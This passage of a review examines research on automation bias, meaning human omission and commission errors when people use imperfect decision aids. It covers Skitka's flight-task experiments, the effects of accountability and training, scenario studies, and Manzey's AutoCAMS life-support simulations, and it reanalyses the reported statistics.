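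| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The implied score of 6.01 out of six is impossible, but rounding can explain the excess. The unaided students got only 82 percent of the 88 ordinary events right, so it would be surprising if they had all responded perfectly to these six. More likely, Skitka credited them with six correct responses because they had no wrong directive to follow. If so, the total slightly understates the benefit of the aid.

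In the 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, the unaided students did better than the aided ones only on the events where the aid failed, although the paper's abstract describes them as having outperformed the aided students. The aid added 11.18 correct responses where it was right, and reduced them by 2.26 on the silent failures and about 3.9 on the wrong directives. If students' behaviour had stayed the same, the gains and losses would have cancelled out at about ten silent failures and ten wrong directives per 100 events, but students who saw the aid fail that often would probably have relied on it less. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, which they would not be in an aircraft.

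Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65 percent, but the table's average of 2.44 misses means it was 59 percent. The total confirms this, since the 3.56 events they caught on average, added to 83.03 and 2.08, make exactly 88.67. The 65 percent probably came from the rate of commission errors, and the catalogue abstract of Skitka's report repeats the wrong figure.

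She also remarked that people were almost exactly as reliable as the aid, which was right on 88 percent of all events. The match was a coincidence. Students who simply obeyed the aid would have scored 88 percent by getting every correctly prompted event right and the other twelve wrong. The actual students made some mistakes when the aid was right, but made up for them by catching more than half of the silent failures and rejecting a third of the wrong directives.

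### Why wrong prompts caught more students than silence

Verifying directives took less effort than scanning for unannounced events, so students who wanted only to save effort should have made fewer commission errors than omission errors. Instead, the students followed 65 percent of the wrong directives (commission errors) and missed 41 percent of the unannounced events (omission errors).

The students were still watching the gauges. They caught 59 percent of unannounced events, even though a gauge stayed in its red zone for only ten seconds. To catch that many through regular glances, a student would have needed to look about every 17 seconds. Yet the same students followed two thirds of the wrong directives. A general loss of vigilance does not easily explain both figures.

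Students may have acted on the prompt before checking the gauge again, in which case the prompt cut checking short, as in Skitka's "short-circuited analysis". An earlier glance could not disprove a new directive, because a gauge that was normal 15 seconds ago might since have turned red. Students may instead have looked at the gauge and followed the aid anyway, or preferred pressing a button to doing nothing. The experiment did not record where they looked, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, because any response to a silent failure counted as noticing it.

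Aviation Today suggested that people may also follow a wrong prompt out of self-doubt. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind, rather than that the computer is wrong. If the same were true of the students, reduced monitoring would indirectly cause discounting, because a student who had been paying little attention would have less confidence in a gauge reading that contradicted the aid. The omission and commission errors would then share an origin, even though the commission error also involved overriding evidence.

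There was little sign that the aid freed the students' attention for other work. Students with the aid did not track the moving target significantly better than students without it, and both groups found the task equally difficult. Both also reported equal effort, but they were asked whether they had tried to track better and respond faster, not whether they had kept checking the gauges. Their answers are therefore consistent with the idea that people save effort by checking less.

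### What the students believed about the aid

The table shows how the aided students' answers after the task correlated with the errors they had made.

| Answer on the questionnaire | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid made responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid took over responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The student put in more effort | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| The aid missed a larger share of events | –0.32 | –0.28 |
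| The aid gave a larger share of wrong directives | –0.35 | –0.44 |

The correlations in the first two rows are what one would expect if a single attitude towards the aid contributed to both kinds of error. They were higher for commission errors, but with 39 students that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.44 runs from about 0.14 to 0.66.

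Even if the correlations were exact, they would not establish that the two errors go together. Two quantities that correlate at 0.44 and 0.66 with the same attitude can have any correlation with each other between –0.38 and 0.97. If the attitude were their only connection, that correlation would be about 0.29 (0.44 × 0.66). Skitka did not report the correlation between the two errors, which would be more informative. The same favourable opinion of the aid might lead a student to make the two errors for different reasons, leaving the gauges unwatched because the aid usually announced events and following its directives because they were usually right.

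Skitka reported that students who found the task less difficult made more commission errors. This is evidence against the idea that students followed wrong directives because the task overwhelmed them, although following directives without checking them would also make the task feel easier.

On the whole, the students underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its directives were right, when both figures were 94 percent. All of them also remembered that the gauges and map were accurate, so they had little reason to trust the aid over a gauge they had just read. It is therefore more plausible that many of the commission errors occurred because students had not looked at the gauges or map than because they had decided the aid was more reliable. However, the students gave these estimates at the end, after the aid had made all its mistakes,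 and may have trusted it more at the start. They also had little to lose by not checking, since they were taking part for course credit.

The last two rows of the table cover students' estimates of how often the aid had failed, so a higher estimate meant a lower opinion of its reliability. The correlations in these rows are negative, which means students who thought the aid less reliable made fewer errors of both kinds. This agrees with the other answers, in which favourable views of the aid went with more errors. Skitka found the pattern contradictory because she read it as showing that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

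Those students may have distrusted the aid because they were more careful, rather than the other way around. A student who missed an event that the aid had failed to announce had no way of knowing about the failure, and one who followed a wrong directive without checking had no reason to think it was wrong. Vigilant students saw more of the aid's failures, so they would have given higher estimates of how often it failed even if their opinion of the aid had no effect on how they used it.

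## Accountability, a second crew member and training tested on both errors

Vigilant students see more of an aid's failures, so their opinions of the aid cannot show what caused their errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to conditions that should change how they work, then counting omission and commission errors. If the two kinds of error share a cause, a condition that acts on that cause should change how often both occur.

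### Accountable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested the effects of accountability, which is the expectation of having to explain one's actions to someone else. They had 181 students do a version of the flight task with an imperfect aid. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, and others for their accuracy, their speed or their tracking of the moving target. A fifth group was not accountable for anything. A second monitor let the researchers record how often students checked the independent evidence.

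Students held accountable for overall performance or for accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and they checked more. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have these effects.

The reduced-checking explanation predicts this pattern, and the speed and tracking groups make the result more convincing. Having to answer to a researcher might make anyone more alert or eager to please, but all four accountable groups had to do so, and errors fell only in the groups that had to justify how well they handled the events. A student who expects to explain her tracking has no extra reason to look at the gauges, and one who expects to explain her speed has a reason to press the button as soon as a prompt appears.

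Two causes could still explain the result. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) quotes the researchers' description of accountability as pressure to "attend to more information" and to integrate it in more complicated ways. More attention would raise *c*, the chance of checking in the three-stage model, while better integration could lower *w*, the chance of siding with the aid after seeing the contradiction. Wilkins also describes an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accountable people gave less weight to the first information they received. In a commission error, the first information is often the aid's prompt, so accountability might reduce anchoring as well as encourage checking.

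A record of checking can help separate these effects. In the earlier example, raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.8 lifted the share of wrong prompts rejected from 34 to 46 percent. If accountability raised checking by that much but the share rose to 60 percent, checking would explain less than half of the improvement. The rest would have to come from people registering more or deferring to the aid less. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that the two kinds of error have partly different causes. They attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to both neglected information and a belief in the aid's superior judgment.

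### How far the accountability result extends

An earlier paper from the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), reported on simulated-cockpit studies with two different populations. People who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less of the bias. But such people may be more careful in general, and when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, the attempt had no significant effect. The experiment with 181 students is stronger evidence because the researchers decided who was accountable for what.

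Accountability may add less for pilots than for students. A student in a laboratory has little at stake, so having to explain her errors gives her a new reason to check. An airline pilot already answers for the safety of a flight and probably carries that sense of responsibility into a simulator.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) describes an experiment in which 52 students tried to identify enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. This suggests that accountable students relied less on the less reliable aid. However, the error count combines missed enemies with false identifications, so it does not show whether accountability affected both. Each of the four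 combinations of reliability and accountability also had only about 13 students, if the researchers divided them evenly.

Wilkins found only these two published experiments on accountability in work with automation, and pointed out that a researcher had been present as an authority figure in earlier studies. People may comply with such a figure for reasons that no longer apply when they work alone. To test this, Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the number of resources shared, the player's score and the automated partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the measure of accountability. The comparison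 group may also have been careless because they believed nobody was collecting data. The experiment did not count omission or commission errors, and Wilkins noted that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still cites accountability for performance or accuracy as having lowered automation bias, which greater proficiency with AI did not reliably do. There is good evidence that people check more when they expect to have to explain their accuracy, at least during an experiment. There is much weaker evidence that a standing policy of accountability would have the same effect at work.

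### A second crew member

Skitka's NASA report also describes an experiment that tested three other remedies at once. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. Each crew received one of three kinds of training, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every directive from the aid. As in the earlier experiment, crews had six chances to make each type of error.

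On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors (31 percent) and 3.25 commission errors (54 percent). Two-person crews made about as many errors of each type as students working alone.

Two people who watched independently should have done much better. If each missed 31 percent of unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, and the pair would make 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. A comparison of 48 crews with 48 crews would very probably have detected so large a difference. (This overstates the expected benefit somewhat, because some events are hard for everyone to notice.)

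However, the second student had other work besides watching the gauges. The researchers gave the co-pilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties, and asked for as many correct answers as possible. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who looked up from the arithmetic and noticed a red gauge still had to alert the pilot before the gauge returned to normal.

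Even with more time to watch, a partner might not have helped. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone, an example of social loafing. Other research suggests that the presence of another person strengthens whatever response is already dominant. Skitka assumed that the dominant response was to monitor the system and respond correctly, and so expected a partner to help. But if students were already in the habit of obeying the aid, a partner's presence might have strengthened that habit.

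The lack of an effect on either error is therefore weak evidence for a shared cause. Social loafing may have offset the benefit of having a second person watching, or the co-pilot may have been too busy to make a difference. The comparison could also have missed a modest benefit, because it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about one error in six and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

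### Orders, reminders and explanations

All the students heard the same warning as in the earlier experiment, that the aid could make mistakes. The three kinds of training differed in what the researchers added to this warning.

| Training | Instruction | Commission errors out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Students can check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| Order to verify | Students must check every directive | 3.31 (55%) |
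| Training about the errors | Students must check every directive; people tend to rely too much on aids, which leads to omission and commission errors | 2.59 (43%) |

The normal group followed 64 percent of the wrong directives, almost the same rate as the aided students in the earlier experiment. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reported that students who learned about the two errors made about a third fewer commission errors. None of the three remedies had a significant effect on omission errors.

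The "Verify" prompt did not help, even though it appeared exactly when students needed to check. If they had merely forgotten to check, the reminder should have worked. But it appeared with correct and incorrect directives alike, so students could not use it to decide which ones to doubt, and they may soon have stopped noticing it.

The order to verify also had no significant effect. Students given the order made an average of 0.53 fewer errors than the normal group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.4 fewer errors to 0.4 more. The order may have done nothing, or it may have helped as much as the training about errors appears to have. The researchers did not record whether students obeyed it.

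Some of the reported statistics are also inconsistent. An *F* statistic is the variance between groups divided by the variance within them, and Skitka reports an *F* of 12.80 for the effect of training on commission errors. If each group contained 32 crews, the reported averages and standard deviations imply an *F* of about 3.8. The variance between groups is about 12.6, so the printed value may be a version of that number. Chance alone would produce an *F* of at least 12.80 in about 2 of every 100,000 experiments, and an *F* of at least 3.8 in about 3 of every 100.

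The smaller value is still significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the experiment ran six tests, one for each of three remedies on each of two errors. If none of the remedies worked and the tests were independent, at least one test would still give a significant result 26 percent of the time.

The comparison between the order to verify and the training about errors is weaker still. Both groups were told to check every directive, so the comparison isolates the benefit of explaining the errors. Skitka reported that the trained group did significantly better, but the standard deviations do not support this. The trained group made 0.72 fewer errors, with a confidence interval from about 1.6 fewer to 0.2 more. The difference of 1.25 errors between the trained group and the normal group is significant by either calculation.

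### Did training separate the two errors?

If the training did reduce commission errors, it may also have reduced omission errors without the experiment detecting it. Commission errors fell by a third. If omission errors had fallen by a third from their average of 1.85, the change would have been only 0.6 errors. With 32 crews in each group, a direct comparison would have detected a change of that size about a quarter of the time.

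The low omission rate adds to the difficulty. Skitka wrote that 51 percent of participants made at least one omission error, but that percentage does not fit the reported average, standard deviation and distribution of errors. It would fit if 51 percent had made two or more. In that case, about half of the crews made at most one omission error, so training could hardly improve their scores.

The size of the effect nevertheless suggests that the training did not simply make students check more in general. Crews resisted an average of 2.16 of the six wrong directives in the normal group and 3.41 in the trained group, an increase of 58 percent. If *c* were the same for both errors and nothing else had changed, the number of unannounced events they caught should also have grown by 58 percent. But crews across the experiment caught an average of 4.15 of these six events, and 58 percent more would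 be 6.55, more than the six that occurred. Even an increase in checking large enough to eliminate omission errors would therefore not account for the whole fall in commission errors, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected such a large drop in omission errors.

This argument depends on the size of the training effect, which is uncertain. If the true effect was at the lower end of the confidence interval, training prevented only about 0.3 commission errors. Crews would then have resisted 16 percent more wrong directives, and the same increase for unannounced events would have lowered omission errors from 1.85 to about 1.2. The experiment would have failed to detect a drop of that size about two times in three. A general increase in checking therefore fits the data if the training effect was small, but not if it was as large as the averages suggest.

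The evidence for a dissociation is suggestive at best. Establishing one requires showing that training changed the two errors by different amounts. A significant change in only one of them is not enough, because the changes themselves may hardly differ. Skitka reported neither a test of the difference nor the average number of omission errors after each kind of training. If training had no effect on omission errors, the two changes would differ by 1.25 errors. That is about 1.9 standard errors, assuming the two scores were unrelated, which is on the edge of significance. The test would be stronger if crews that made more of one error also made more of the other, and weaker if omission errors had fallen even slightly.

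### What the training may have changed

The training covered both errors, and its stated purpose included teaching students to monitor the system even when the aid was silent. But verifying directives takes much less effort than scanning for unannounced events, so students may have accepted both lessons and acted only on the easier one. If so, training would have raised *c* for wrong directives and left it unchanged for silent failures.

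This would also explain why accountability reduced both errors. A student who must later explain her accuracy has a reason to scan throughout the task, because a missed event counts against her as much as a wrong response. On this view, both errors can come from too little checking, even though they respond differently to training.

Alternatively, the training may have lowered *w*. Students learned that people tend to follow an aid's recommendation even when the gauges show it is wrong, and this may have made them readier to believe a gauge that contradicted the aid. The same lesson would do little to reduce omission errors if most of them occur because nobody looked. Unlike the accountability experiment, this one did not record checking, so it cannot show whether trained students looked more often or trusted what they saw more.

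Or the students may have become warier of directives. A group that ignored one directive in three at random would make fewer commission errors without checking anything, and just as many omission errors. It would also fail to follow many correct directives. Skitka did not report how trained students responded when the aid was correct, which would show whether they had become better at telling correct directives from wrong ones or only less willing to follow them.

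### The same remedies with professional crews

Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots at NASA Ames. All the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the experiment could not show whether a second pilot helped. Skitka gave this limitation as the main reason for including one-person crews in the student experiment. The pilots still showed automation bias, and training had no effect on their errors.

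This result does not support the dissociation found with students, but it is not strong evidence against it either. A realistic flight can include only a few automation failures, and crews who make few errors, or the same errors whatever their training, reveal little about the effects of training. Pilots have also spent years practising their responses to cockpit warnings, so a short explanation of automation bias may not change those responses even if it changes how students treat an aid they have just started using.

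The crews' omission errors varied with how critical the missed event was. A single tendency to stop watching would not by itself produce this variation. If crews are more likely to catch critical events, they may be dividing their attention as an ideal monitor with limited time would, or those events may just be easier to notice. Either way, an omission rate depends partly on which events the researchers choose.

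In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is accurate if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students who had learned about both errors followed 43 percent of the wrong directives. The pilot experiment and the failure of the "Verify" prompt also support it. But the conclusion does not separate omission errors from commission errors, so it leaves out that the training appeared to reduce commission errors by a third. It also rests partly on evidence from training that consisted of verbal warnings, which may affect people less than practice with an aid that fails.

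## Written scenarios with the gauge readings in plain view

The training experiment did not show whether students who followed a wrong directive had failed to check the gauges or had checked them and sided with the aid anyway. Skitka expected the answer to show whether commission errors are lapses of vigilance, like omission errors, or happen because an aid changes how people interpret the other evidence.

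In the last three studies of her NASA report, Skitka removed the need to check the gauges. Students read a short story that gave contradictory readings from a computer and a set of gauges, and then chose what to do. Each question stated how often each source was right. Before choosing, the students had to show that they understood what each source recommended. In the three-stage model, this sets *c* and *r* to 1, so only *w* can lead a student to side with the computer. Skitka reasoned that a systematic preference for the computer would support discounting as the explanation, and that the lack of one would support "short-circuited analysis".

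### An engine, a car and a reactor

Seventy students imagined flying an airliner that began to handle badly after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for every combination of the computer's reliability (50, 80 or 90 percent), the gauges' reliability (the same three values) and the distance to the nearest airport (near or far). Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges.

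Both sources indicated a need for action in the aircraft story, but only one did in the other two stories, and Skitka varied which one. Some of the 69 students in the car study read that the computer warned of lost oil pressure and advised them to stop at once, while the gauges looked normal. The rest read that the gauges showed the problem but the computer detected nothing wrong. The driver was in either a safe or a dangerous part of town. The 61 students in the nuclear study had to decide whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. Shutting it down would cut off electricity to thousands of people. In half of their choices, an overheating reactor left running could release radioactivity. This study used only two levels of reliability, 80 and 90 percent, so there were eight choices.

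| Scenario | Students | Average score | Choices that followed the computer (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | 70 | 0.01 | 46–55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 43–56% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 44–60% |

None of the averages differed significantly from zero, and the intervals rule out a strong overall preference for the computer. In all three studies, students sided with a source more often when it was more reliable. In the aircraft study, they split about evenly when the two sources were equally reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

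Skitka concluded that people do not discount the gauges once they know the readings, so the commission errors in the flight task must come from not checking the gauges. Omission and commission errors would then both result from a lack of vigilance. She called this the most encouraging result of the project, because designers can make gauges easier to notice, whereas a habit of discounting them would be very hard to change.

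### A preference for acting

The average of 0.04 in the nuclear study combines two large and opposite preferences, because students favoured whichever source indicated that they should act. When the computer recommended a shutdown, the average was 0.36, which means that students followed the computer in 68 percent of their choices. When the gauges indicated the need for a shutdown and the computer reported that all was well, the average was −0.38, and students followed the computer in 31 percent of their choices.

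The car study showed the same preference in a weaker form. Students followed the computer in about 57 percent of choices when it told them to stop and in about 35 percent when it found nothing wrong. (The second figure follows from the overall average and the group sizes. Skitka wrote that half the students read each version, but her averages for the first group are all multiples of 1/47, so 47 of the 69 must have been in it. Giving both versions equal weight would move the car study's average to about −0.09, still not significantly different from zero.)

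The preference depended on what was at risk. Drivers favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. In the nuclear study, students favoured a shutdown in both conditions, but much more strongly when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

Skitka called this a bias, because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But, as with the pilots' fire warning, this can be the better choice when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that the computer is right 80 percent of the time and reports overheating, the gauges are right 90 percent of the time and show nothing wrong, and their errors are independent. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, the odds of it are now

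(0.8/0.2) × (0.1/0.9) = 4/9,

or a chance of about 31 percent. A supervisor should then shut the reactor down if leaving an overheating reactor running is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If only one such alarm in a thousand would be real before considering either source, it would have to be about 2,250 times as bad. The story did not say how common overheating was, so the students' choices could have been sensible or not. The effects of risk do suggest that they were weighing costs. Even the aircraft result fits, since a distant airport makes it worse to shut down the wrong engine whichever engine that is.

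Another possible explanation is that students anchored on the first message, which in the car and nuclear stories always came from the source that called for action. But the computer also came first in the aircraft story, and students did not favour it there.

Evidence from outside automation suggests that the preference for acting is real but far from universal. The reference entry *action bias* gives the example of goalkeepers, who usually dive to one side on penalty kicks although they would do better to stay in the middle. It adds that people are especially likely to favour action when others expect it of them, which fits a reactor supervisor better than a driver alone at night. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, so someone who fears blame might prefer to do nothing.

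The nuclear study gives a rough idea of how far a preference for acting could push the two errors apart. Its 68 and 31 percent can serve as values of *w* for a wrong call to act and a wrong all-clear. If everyone registered the contradiction, these would also be the commission and omission error rates. With the earlier values of 0.6 for *c* and 0.95 for *r*, the rates would be 82 and 61 percent. The gap shrinks from 37 points to 21 because a preference for acting affects only people who know that the sources disagree. The numbers would differ in a task like Skitka's flight simulation, where the gauges were always right, but the direction would be the same. Better checking would reduce both errors and, if *w* stayed the same, widen the gap between them.

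Action bias may therefore help to explain why students in the flight task followed wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events. The task could have tested this, because some wrong directives were to press a different button from the one the gauges called for. A preference for acting is no reason to choose one button over the other, so action bias should produce extra commission errors only when the gauges called for no response. Skitka did not report whether students made more errors in those cases.

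### How far the scenarios rule out discounting

The scenarios are good evidence that students did not, on average, dismiss a gauge merely because a computer contradicted it. But because the stories ensured that students took in what the gauges showed, the results are equally consistent with people in the flight task failing to look at a gauge and with their looking but not registering the reading. Both might count as poor vigilance, but a reminder to look would help only with the failure to look.

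Students in the car study also sometimes discounted the gauges. When the gauges were one step more reliable than the computer (80 percent against 50, or 90 against 80), students whose computer told them to stop still did so in 33 percent of choices in one case and 44 percent in the other, even though they knew that the more reliable source contradicted it. A preference for stopping explains this better than respect for computers does, since students also favoured the gauges when the gauges called for a stop. Still, the result means that people can commit commission errors with the contradicting evidence in front of them, which is inconsistent with a pure vigilance account.

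People can also steadily prefer one source even when the average is near zero. In the aircraft study, the most common individual averages were −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka inferred that some students systematically favoured the gauges and others the computer. But a milder preference could produce the same averages. In six of the 18 choices, the two sources were equally reliable. A student who otherwise always followed the more reliable source, but chose the computer in every tie, would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges 6 times, for an average of (12 − 6)/18 = 0.33. Many of these students may therefore have had a preference that only broke ties, which would do no harm in a task where the gauges are always right.

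The nuclear study is harder to explain this way. Students who broke every tie in the same direction would have averaged 0.5 or −0.5, but the students' averages were spread evenly from −1 to +1. Those at +1 followed the computer even when the gauges were more reliable, though some of them may have shut the reactor down every time. *Is it auto or manual?* reports at least two groups of users, identified by their response times in experiments with a decision aid of stated accuracy, so Skitka's students may well have used different strategies too. Her personality questionnaires did not identify who favoured the computer. Each study produced one weak correlation, with a different trait each time.

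Stating the reliabilities also made the scenarios a weak test of the authority account. A student who has just read that the computer is right 50 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent is unlikely to think the computer has better judgment. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people overestimated the accuracy of the two weaker versions of an AI advisor and relied on them less once they learned the true figures. Skitka's scenarios may have corrected an exaggerated belief in the computer before students made any choices. This objection is weaker for her flight task, since those students already knew that the gauges were more reliable.

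People who use an aid at work more often judge it from experience than from a stated percentage, and experience can teach them less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 21 percent of the time and a consistently right one 67 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 48 percent for the wrong chatbot and 38 percent for the right one.

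A stated percentage may also change opinions more than behaviour. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) tested people's use of a phishing-detection system. Feedback brought both participants' reported trust and their behaviour closer to the system's true reliability, while a description of that reliability raised only their reported trust. Skitka's students could only report what they would do. They also answered up to 18 questions that differed in little except the percentages, which must have encouraged them to base their answers on those numbers.

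The students also had nothing else to do while they decided. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* (2024) reports that people relied on an AI appropriately when decisions demanded little mental effort, but tended to rely on it too much when decisions demanded a lot. A pilot with a failing engine faces a more mentally demanding decision than a student with a questionnaire.

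An experiment with a guide robot suggests that a realistic emergency can make people more willing to trust a faulty machine. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, researchers staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes before. According to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*, people in earlier research without a realistic emergency had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. In follow-up tests, most people did not leave through the entrance even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Action bias cannot easily explain this, because leaving through the entrance was also an action. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, but they did not compare it with a human guide, and the participants may have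 assumed that an experiment would not put them in danger.

Kahn and colleagues tested something closer to a real decision than Skitka did, while still making sure that people looked at the evidence first. They showed 236 military cadets and 702 members of the public pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture contained enough evidence to show this, the public switched to the wrong answer in about 18 percent of cases and the cadets in about 8 percent. The number of trials suggests that these cases include some in which people had already chosen the wrong answer, so the rates among those who started out right were probably higher. Neither group was significantly more likely to change an answer for an AI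 than for a human.

This supports Skitka's view that the automated source has no special influence on people once they have examined the evidence. The remaining errors do not clearly show discounting either, because the public had identified only 52 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, and people that unsure of their own judgment may reasonably defer to advice.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found the opposite in *Trust and reliance on AI*. Participants had money at stake, and merely knowing that advice came from an AI led them to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which often left them worse off. They overrode their own judgment, so more vigilance would not have helped.

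## What operators checked before accepting a wrong diagnosis

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied what people do when they have to look up the evidence themselves. Skitka's work could not show this, because her scenarios gave students the gauge readings and the flight task she wanted to explain had not recorded what students looked at. Manzey's group used a simulation called AutoCAMS. It hides most readings until the operator clicks on them, and it logs every click.

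### A life-support system with hidden readings

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and an aid displays a diagnosis. The operator has to send the right repair order and keep the affected subsystem stable for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If she sends the wrong order, the alarm stays red and she has to find the real fault. Meanwhile, she records the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicks an icon whenever it appears.

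The operator's independent evidence consists of tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, each shown for ten seconds after a click. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) worked out the minimum needed to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately complex ones required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two interventions in the system to see how it reacted. They then compared this minimum with what people had opened between the alarm and their first repair order.

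These "necessary" readings were distinct from a larger set of "relevant" ones, which were useful but dispensable. Over three 40-minute blocks in which the aid was almost always right, people opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings but continued to open about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones. They were therefore becoming complacent if judged by the relevant readings, but more efficient if judged by the necessary ones.

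The list of necessary readings provides part of the norm that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It defines a complete check but does not establish whether one is worth the effort. If a check took 10 seconds and a wrong repair order wasted 90 seconds, checking would save time only if more than one diagnosis in nine was wrong. However, the researchers had explicitly warned people to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, so anyone who skipped a check was ignoring an instruction.

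Action bias can't easily explain commission errors in this task. The alarm was genuine even when the diagnosis was wrong, so the right and wrong responses were both repair orders.

### How much people had checked

Manzey and colleagues summarise an early experiment by the group in which 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. These participants had generally checked its diagnoses too little, and few people made the error after a complete check, as the reduced-checking explanation predicts.

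Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), found a much higher error rate but a similar pattern. Of 23 engineering students, 74 percent followed a wrong diagnosis, and about four fifths of those had not checked it completely. Even during the first nine faults, when the aid's diagnoses were all correct, students who later made the error opened 49 percent of the relevant readings, while those who later avoided it opened 89 percent.

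In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 engineering students one of three aids. One only diagnosed the fault, one also listed the necessary actions, and one carried out the actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Between 36 and 50 percent of each group followed it, with no significant difference between the aids. Of another 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Skitka's flight task had no such comparison with unaided participants for commission errors.

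As in the flight task, the aid still helped overall. Students with an aid diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent for students without one. Even counting the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, aided students got about 98 percent of the 19 faults right.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The second experiment, with 88 students, produced a similar split.

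| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 (74%) | about 14 | about 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 (43%) | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 6 | 5 |

(The counts for Bahner and colleagues follow from their percentages. Manzey and colleagues give the error rate in that experiment as 75 percent, which would be 18 of 24, but the original researchers had excluded one of the 24 participants.)

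The error rates are hard to compare because each person encountered only one wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. A rate therefore depends heavily on that particular fault and on how well people had learned the system. In the last experiment, for example, only students who had passed a 45-minute skills test could take part, and half of them had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis. The division between complete and incomplete checks is more informative. About 19 of the 46 errors followed a complete check, so incomplete checking cannot be the only cause of commission errors.

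### Looking without registering

Manzey and colleagues doubted that people who opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid were discounting the evidence, because students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed a conflict and were trying to resolve it. The two groups' reading times had not differed while the aid was working correctly.

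The researchers suggested that these students still opened the readings as a routine but had stopped paying attention to them. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking directly at. They thought it unlikely that the students had trouble understanding the readings, since the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

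The timing evidence has weaknesses. The average covers all 18 students who made the error, including the seven who had not opened everything and may never have displayed the contradictory information. A student who noticed the contradiction but immediately sided with the aid might not have slowed down either.

A follow-up experiment tested the idea more directly. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported this experiment, which is also the second experiment in the 2012 paper. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which fault the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

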